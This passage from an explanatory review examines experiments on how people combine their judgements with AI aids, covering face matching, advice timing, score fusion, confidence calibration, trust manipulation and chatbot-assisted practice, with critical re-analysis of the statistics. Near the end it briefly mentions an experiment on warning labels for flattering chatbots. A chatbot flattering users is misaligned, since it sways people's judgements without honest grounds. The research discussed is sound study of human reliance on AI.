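Only the group with bare answers rated their trust in AI, and only after the task. These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of possible improvement that people achieved (r = −0.04). With 56 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.22, a range that includes the 0.18 correlation between trust before use and the same kind of measure in the 2024 experiment. The trust questions were also about the use of AI in general, and someone can object to face recognition while believing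 that it works. People's estimates of this system's accuracy correlated 0.38 with their accuracy when using it, although they also gave these estimates after the task.

### Telling people that the same aid is better or worse

If trust affects joint accuracy, changing what people believe about an aid should change c and e even if the aid stays the same. In the first of Kokje and colleagues' experiments from January 2026, 94 people judged four blocks of 48 pairs. One block had no advice, and the other three had predictions from the same real program, which was right about 92.7% of the time. The screen listed the program's accuracy as 95% in one of these three blocks, 70% in another and unknown in the third.

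Converted from odds into percentages, the statistical model in the paper gives these figures for a typical participant and a typical pair:

| Stated accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

Believing that the aid was worse seems to have made people catch more of its errors but also reject slightly more of its right answers. The aid was right 92.7% of the time, so the extra rejections lowered joint accuracy more (by about 0.9 points) than the extra caught errors raised it (by about 0.5 points).

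Direct comparisons found no statistically significant differences between the three blocks with advice, and only 14 pairs had wrong predictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People were most accurate on average when they didn't know how good the aid was, but even then the group did not outperform the aid.

After each block, participants rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were in their decisions and, where they had advice, how useful it had been. In the blocks with advice, neither rating was about people's unaided ability. In a later experiment in the same paper, showing similarity scores beside the answers raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and people more often called their individual answers definite. Their end-of-block ratings showed no matching rise in confidence or usefulness, so someone who had only those ratings would have concluded that the scores made no difference.

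### Showing the advice later

People might use an aid better if they committed to an answer before seeing its advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with a program whose predictions were right 92.5% of the time. Participants knew that the program could be wrong but not how often.

In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the advice, and did so on 26.5% of pairs. They followed advice they had asked for more readily than advice that appeared automatically. On pairs where they didn't ask, they missed correct advice but also avoided wrong advice, and overall they were about as accurate as when the advice always appeared.

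In another experiment, 86 people gave a first answer alone and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds. The table compares this with a block in which the advice appeared beside the faces. The program's answer counts as accepted if the person's final answer matched it, even if the person never saw it.

| | Advice beside the faces | Advice only after a contradictory answer |
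|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (c) | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected (e) | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Joint accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In their experiment, however, people's final answers showed the opposite pattern, with delayed advice leading them to end up with more of the program's right answers and more of its wrong ones. The paper reports less over-reliance because it counts only cases where people saw wrong advice and accepted it. It leaves out another 1.9% of cases, in which a person made the same mistake as the program on her own, so the advice never appeared and nothing prompted her to look again.

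When the program contradicted them, people changed their answer 59% of the time if the program was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. If they had never changed an answer, they would have been right in 88.3% of cases, and if they had always changed it, they would have matched the program's 92.5%. They did slightly better than both because they could tell good advice from bad. They did this much better than Hua and colleagues' participants, who judged harder faces that quickly disappeared.

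This is the only group average in these face-matching experiments that exceeds the accuracy of a highly accurate aid. The gain is 0.7 points, or about a quarter of a pair in a block of 40, and the paper reports no test of it. Even if all 3,440 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points either way, larger than the gain itself. The difference between the two ways of presenting advice was not statistically significant.

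Participants also rated their confidence in their final answer each time the program contradicted them. They were more confident when they rightly rejected its advice than when they wrongly accepted or rejected it. When they rightly accepted it, they were no more confident than when they were wrong. Someone guided by that confidence would learn that rejecting advice works and that accepting it is doubtful, although with this program accepting was right more often. Participants didn't give these ratings when the advice appeared beside the faces, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the delay changed their confidence.

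### Combining two judgements by calculation

An airport could avoid the problem of when to override by having the officer and the software produce their answers independently, then combining them with a formula. Researchers call this fusion, and Carragher and Hancock describe it as a weighted average of the independent judgements. They cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which fusion was more accurate than either people or algorithms alone. In one version, combining a single trained facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's produced no errors on the test.

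Fusion cannot work if each party reports only SAME or DIFFERENT. When they disagree, the formula has to side with one of them, and the best it can do is always to side with the more accurate one. It needs to know how sure each party is. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell matches from mismatches by a number called d′, the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of pair produce, in units of their random variation. If the errors are unrelated and the formula weighs the evidence ideally,

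d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²).

An accuracy of 82.2% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.85, and 95% to about 3.29. Together they give a d′ of 3.77, or 97.0% accuracy. The table compares this with other ways to combine the same two parties.

| Whose judgement counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A coin toss decides | 88.6% |
| The person decides, as in 2024 | 91.3% |
| The aid always decides | 95.0% |
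| The person's certainty is weighed against the aid's bare answer | 95.7% |
| Both parties' certainty is weighed | 97.0% |

People seem to benefit little from seeing the software's scores, although an officer could in principle use them to do this weighing in her head. Adding the scores did not significantly improve accuracy for Carragher and Hancock's participants, and Mueller and colleagues' participants used them to adjust their confidence without becoming better at telling faces apart. A formula's weights can be based on measured accuracy, whereas the 2024 participants had only their impressions to go on and underrated both themselves and the aid. The formula also uses the officer's judgement as it was before a label influenced it.

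Real gains would be smaller than the table suggests, because people and programs find some of the same faces difficult. Averaging their judgements does not help when the same change of hairstyle misleads both. Carragher and Hancock found that human accuracy on matching pairs correlated 0.56 with the similarity scores of the program behind their simulated aids, while the correlation for mismatching pairs was weaker, at −0.27.

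Fusion would also take the final decision away from the officer, and the software occasionally matches two people who are plainly of different sexes. Carragher and Hancock therefore want her to be able to flag glaring errors. If she flagged every disagreement, she would be overriding the software again, and the same break-even ratio would apply.

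## Experiments that change trust or self-confidence on purpose

To find out whether a change in trust or self-confidence helps or harms joint decisions, researchers have to change one or the other in randomly chosen people and then measure accuracy, because correlations between ratings and accuracy can't show cause and effect. For example, an airport could give a random half of its passport officers a course that lowers their confidence in their ability to match faces, then compare the two halves' accuracy a month later.

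The comparison would have to show that the officers' ratings changed, that they then changed which advice they accepted or overrode, and that more of their final decisions were correct. It would also have to rule out other effects of the course. If the course teaches officers something about faces, they may do better for that reason alone. Several of the experiments below have this problem.

### Shifting a rating and calibrating it

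Researchers can raise or lower a person's confidence by about the same amount in every case, or they can try to match it to the person's chance of being right in each case. Suppose the software is correct for 80% of travellers, whether their photographs are recent or old. The officer is correct for 95% of travellers with recent photographs and 65% of those with old ones. If half of the travellers have old photographs, she is also correct for 80% overall.

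If she is equally sure of every answer, she can't use her confidence to decide when to follow the software. The final decisions will be 80% accurate whether her confidence is raised until she always follows her own judgement or lowered until she always follows the software. But if she learns to be 95% sure with recent photographs and 65% sure with old ones, she can follow her own judgement on the recent ones and the software on the old ones. The final decisions will then be 87.5% accurate. Her average confidence is still 80%, so a questionnaire about her general ability might show no change.

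### Feedback on one's own confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy. The task was the same as in Li and colleagues' experiment, judging from a short profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. To measure miscalibration, the researchers sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated

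calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|).

If someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives another ten with 60% confidence and gets six right, her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A person can have a low error even if her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. For example, someone who is 75% sure of every answer and gets 75% of them right has an error of zero.

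In a first study of 94 people, those with larger calibration errors made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). This link is partly arithmetic, because if two overconfident people state the same confidence, the one who gets fewer answers right has both a larger calibration error and more mistakes.

The next study compared three ways of improving calibration in 241 people who worked without an AI. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong, and another could bet coins on their answers. A third group judged 20 extra cases and learned after each one the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. Feedback and thinking of reasons both reduced calibration error, but betting did not detectably reduce it. People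 in the control group were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and reasons groups did.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Of 117 people, 57 had the feedback session first and 60 went straight to the main task. Everyone gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own answer.

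The feedback group's confidence was better calibrated, as intended. There was no detectable difference between the feedback and control groups in how often participants switched to the AI's answer. But when participants in the feedback group disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer, their own or the AI's, was given with more confidence. They also made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI was right, which the researchers count as less under-reliance. Over-reliance did not change detectably.

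The feedback group's final decisions were also more accurate than those of the control group or the AI alone. But the feedback group's first answers, at 78%, were already more accurate than the AI's, and seeing its advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Unlike the control group, they had practised with the right answers, so they may simply have become better at judging incomes.

That would also reduce measured under-reliance. Suppose the AI is right on 15 cases, and a person accepts its advice a quarter of the time when she disagrees with it. If she first gets 11 of these cases right, she ends with three wrong on average, or 20%. If practice raises her first score to 12, she ends with 2.25 wrong on average, or 15%, although she treats the advice as before. Ma and colleagues recognise this problem and also report accuracy on only those cases where the person and the AI first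 disagreed. This accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups.

Siding with the more confident party also had a drawback. Feedback reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but increased them when the AI's confidence was misleading. Even a well-calibrated AI is often misleading in this sense. In the first study's 20 cases, the AI was right on nine of its ten high-confidence answers and six of its ten low-confidence ones. Its confidence was therefore misleading in seven cases, and in six of those it gave a right answer that a confident person might reject.

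### Telling people that they overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their own performance. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning questions about short passages, with advice from an AI. People who overrated themselves relied on the AI significantly less than others, and so missed some of its good advice.

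To correct these self-assessments, the researchers designed a tutorial that revealed the right answers and explained, for each mistake, why the right answer was right and the person's choice was wrong. People judged their own performance much more accurately afterwards, and those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately. Among all participants who had misjudged themselves, however, the improvements in reliance and accuracy were not statistically significant.

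After the tutorial, people who had underrated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately and got fewer questions right. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done gave these people the false impression that they were better than the AI. The tutorial did not change trust in the AI, just as feedback did not change trust in Holland and Neyedli's experiment. If self-confidence changed and trust did not, relative trust would have risen among people who had overrated themselves and fallen among those who had underrated themselves. Lee and Moray's rule would then predict that the overraters would rely on the AI more and the underraters would rely on it less.

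Correcting people's self-assessments could do harm in a case like the 2024 face-matching experiment. Participants underrated both themselves and the aid, but they underrated themselves more, so they put the aid's lead at 24 points instead of 13. Correcting only their opinion of themselves would have lowered that estimate to 6 points, less than half the real lead, and they might then have overridden more of the aid's right answers.

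But regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern without any tutorial. Someone who underrates herself on a short test may have had a lucky score, which will probably be lower next time, and the reverse is true of someone who overrates herself. To show that a tutorial harms underestimators, researchers must compare them with underestimators who did not take it, because comparing the same people before and after the tutorial would include the effect of regression to the mean.

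### Potential gains from shaping self-confidence

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) distinguish calibrating a person's confidence from shaping it. Shaping means moving confidence to a chosen level, whether or not that level matches the person's accuracy. They report that shaping could improve the joint performance of a person and an AI by up to 47.6% or 51.6%. These figures assume perfect control over people's confidence, and nobody achieved them in practice.

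The researchers had 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. People moved a slider towards "increase" or "decrease", and its distance from the middle counted as their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The table shows how often they accepted the AI's prediction when it contradicted theirs.

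| | Low confidence in first answer | High confidence in first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

People accepted correct AI advice 47.6% more often, in relative terms, when they had been unsure than when they had been confident, and they accepted wrong advice 51.6% less often when they had been confident. Takayanagi and colleagues treat these differences as the gains from lowering confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong. But they compared answers people had already given with high or low confidence, and the people or the companies may have differed in other ways.

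Even if confidence caused the whole difference, changing it would raise joint accuracy by only 4 to 5 percentage points, assuming that people disagreed with the AI on half of all cases and that the four combinations in the table were equally common. Lowering confidence would add about 13 right decisions per 100 cases in which a confident person disagreed with a correct AI. Raising it would add about 22 per 100 cases in which an unconfident person disagreed with a wrong AI. To achieve this gain, the system would have to detect when the AI was wrong, and then it could just give the right answer.

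Takayanagi and colleagues varied two things at random, one of which was the tone of the summaries. They rewrote each summary in a positive, neutral and negative tone without changing its facts, and people were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than the neutral one. This is evidence that wording can change trial confidence, but they report no test of whether tone affected reliance or joint accuracy. Using a more positive summary to raise an investor's self-confidence would also distort the evidence she has to judge.

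They also described the AI as 80% accurate on some cases and 51% accurate on others. When the AI's advice contradicted their own answer, people accepted it 36.3% of the time if it was labelled 80% accurate and 26.9% of the time if it was labelled 51% accurate. The label made the most difference when people were confident in their own answer, with acceptance rising from 16.0% under the lower label to 29.8% under the higher one. These results show that a claim about accuracy can change reliance, but the researchers did not ask how much people trusted the AI. Kokje and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of whether such claims are likely to improve people's accuracy. Telling people that the same face-recognition program was better or worse made no detectable difference to how accurate they were.

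### Estimating who is likelier to be right

An earlier project by Ma, Lei and colleagues, *Who Should I Trust* (2023), estimated for each case whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. Participants first judged 20 people's incomes alone. A program inferred the rules they seemed to be using, which they could then correct. The program estimated how likely a participant was to be right on a new case by applying those rules to similar past cases with known answers, giving more weight to the closest ones. The researchers used the AI's stated confidence as the estimate of its chance of being right.

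In a test with 30 people, these estimates correlated 0.48 with people's actual accuracy. When only the person or only the AI would be right, the method correctly identified which one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a simpler method that used only the AI's confidence.

The main experiment had usable data from 289 participants in five groups. One group saw estimates of how likely they and the AI each were to be right. A second group had to answer before seeing the AI's advice when they were more likely to be right than the AI, and saw the advice first when the AI was. A third group saw the AI's explanation but not its answer when they were more likely to be right. The other two groups served as comparisons.

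| What people saw | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates as well as the AI's answer | 75.8% |
| Advice before or after their own answer, depending on the estimates | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden when they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so people using any of the three new methods were more accurate on average than either the AI or people working alone. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the new methods added less than one correct decision in 20. Only the group with the changing order was significantly more accurate at the 5% level (p = 0.027), while the other two comparisons gave p = 0.078.

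People in these groups agreed less with the AI's wrong answers, although the difference was also not quite significant for the group that saw both estimates. Agreement with the AI's right answers did not change detectably. Part of the reduction in the last group must come from hiding the AI's answer, since people couldn't copy an answer they weren't shown.

Showing both estimates and changing the order helped most clearly when the AI was confident but wrong. A person who sees only that the AI is 80% sure has little reason to disagree with it, but she may keep her answer if she learns that she is right 90% of the time on similar cases. But about a quarter of the participants who saw both estimates said they ignored them, and almost as many doubted that a program could judge their ability.

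In a final survey, the groups did not differ detectably in trust in the AI or confidence in their decisions. Ma and colleagues describe the result as more appropriate trust, but they infer this from which of the AI's answers people accepted. If trust is defined as an attitude, the experiment changed reliance, and probably joint accuracy, without a detectable change in trust.

### Showing how the aid reached its answer

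In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In one block of 100 missions, students saw only the recommendation and how the aid ranked these factors by importance. In another, they also saw its calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

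When students could see the aid's calculations, they accepted more of its right recommendations and rejected about as many of its wrong ones, so joint accuracy rose. They also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more. But they became more inclined to agree with it in general, even though the display often showed the source of its errors, such as a condition it had missed.

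The gain in accuracy doesn't show that trust improved decisions. The calculations also gave students information about the vehicles, which could have helped them find the answer themselves. Students rated their trust only after each block, when they already knew from feedback how well they had done. Among students who were also shown how confident the aid was, seeing the calculations improved their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones but did not detectably raise their trust. This is only weak evidence that the two effects are separate, because the calculations' effect on trust did not differ significantly between students who saw the aid's confidence and those who didn't.

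About half of the students saw that confidence information, which described the aid as "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. Overall, it had no detectable effect on trust, reliance or accuracy. Students who saw it rejected more recommendations when the aid was less confident, including more right ones as well as more wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming on aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow the aid blindly, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

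### Feedback on how people use a chatbot

The August 2026 experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* aimed instead to preserve what people could do without AI. Participants practised fractions with a chatbot that gave hints by default and complete answers on request, and then took a test alone. After each practice question, some received a short message describing how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. The message did not tell them how much help to ask for next time.

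This feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer, mainly by interrupting a habit. People who had just asked for a complete answer asked for another on the next question 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. On the later test, people who had received feedback got about 65% of the questions right, compared with 60% for other chatbot users, a difference of about a third of a question out of six. People who had practised without AI also got 65%. Both effects were significant in the preregistered one-sided tests but would narrowly have missed the 5% level in two-sided tests.

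Feedback did not make people detectably better at predicting their test scores, so better self-assessment probably doesn't explain the result. Feedback also barely changed accuracy while the chatbot was available, which was 79% with feedback alone and 77% with no intervention. Instead of getting feedback, some participants earned fewer points when they asked for more help. They used the chatbot less but did not do detectably better on the test.

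### Raising a rating or making it more accurate

The table shows what changed in each experiment.

| Intervention | Rating | Reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on confidence (Ma and colleagues, 2024) | Confidence better calibrated | Sided more often with the more confident party | Rose, as did accuracy before advice |
| Tutorial (He and colleagues) | Self-assessment more accurate, trust unchanged | Better among overestimators, worse among underestimators | No significant overall gain, and worse among underestimators |
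| Changed tone (Takayanagi and colleagues) | Trial confidence rose | No test reported | No test reported |
| Estimates of who is likelier to be right (Ma and colleagues, 2023) | No detectable change | Less agreement with wrong advice | Rose by 3 to 5 points |
| Aid's calculations (Tatasciore and colleagues) | Trust rose | Accepted more right advice | Rose |
| Aid's confidence (Tatasciore and colleagues) | No detectable change | No overall change | No detectable change |
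| Feedback on chatbot use (*Designing Against Deskilling*) | Self-assessment no more accurate | Fewer requests for complete answers | Little difference during practice |

None of these experiments showed that a change in rated trust or self-confidence, rather than something else in the intervention, made joint decisions more accurate. The clearest gains came from giving people information about individual cases, and a change in their ratings may have been a by-product. The experiment with warning labels on flattering chatbots also suggests this, because the labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

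Raising or lowering everyone's confidence can still be useful if people consistently rely too much on themselves or too much on the aid. Takayanagi and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly when each would help, assuming that confidence caused the differences in acceptance. A person who became confident would make 22 more right decisions per 100 disagreements in which the AI was wrong, and 13 fewer per 100 in which it was right. Raising confidence would therefore improve joint accuracy if the AI was right in less than about 63% of disagreements, and lowering it would help if the AI was right more often. In the 2024 face-matching experiment, the aid would have been right in roughly four out of five disagreements, so lowering participants' confidence in their own answers would probably have helped, even though they already underrated themselves.

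Such a shift stops being useful if the aid gets worse, or if the user moves to a task she is better at. Case-by-case calibration adapts more easily, but it requires practice cases with known answers, and it can help only if the person and the aid tend to make different mistakes. It can also be slow, because the officer can get feedback on her confidence only if she judges each face before seeing the software's answer.

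An experiment comparing the two approaches directly would give all participants the same practice cases and correct answers. One randomly chosen group would then see how accurate they had been at each level of confidence. A second would receive a message intended to raise or lower their confidence in every answer equally, and a third would receive no further information. Extra practice could not explain any advantage of the first group over the others. If the first group made better final decisions without giving better initial answers, better-calibrated confidence would be the most likely reason.
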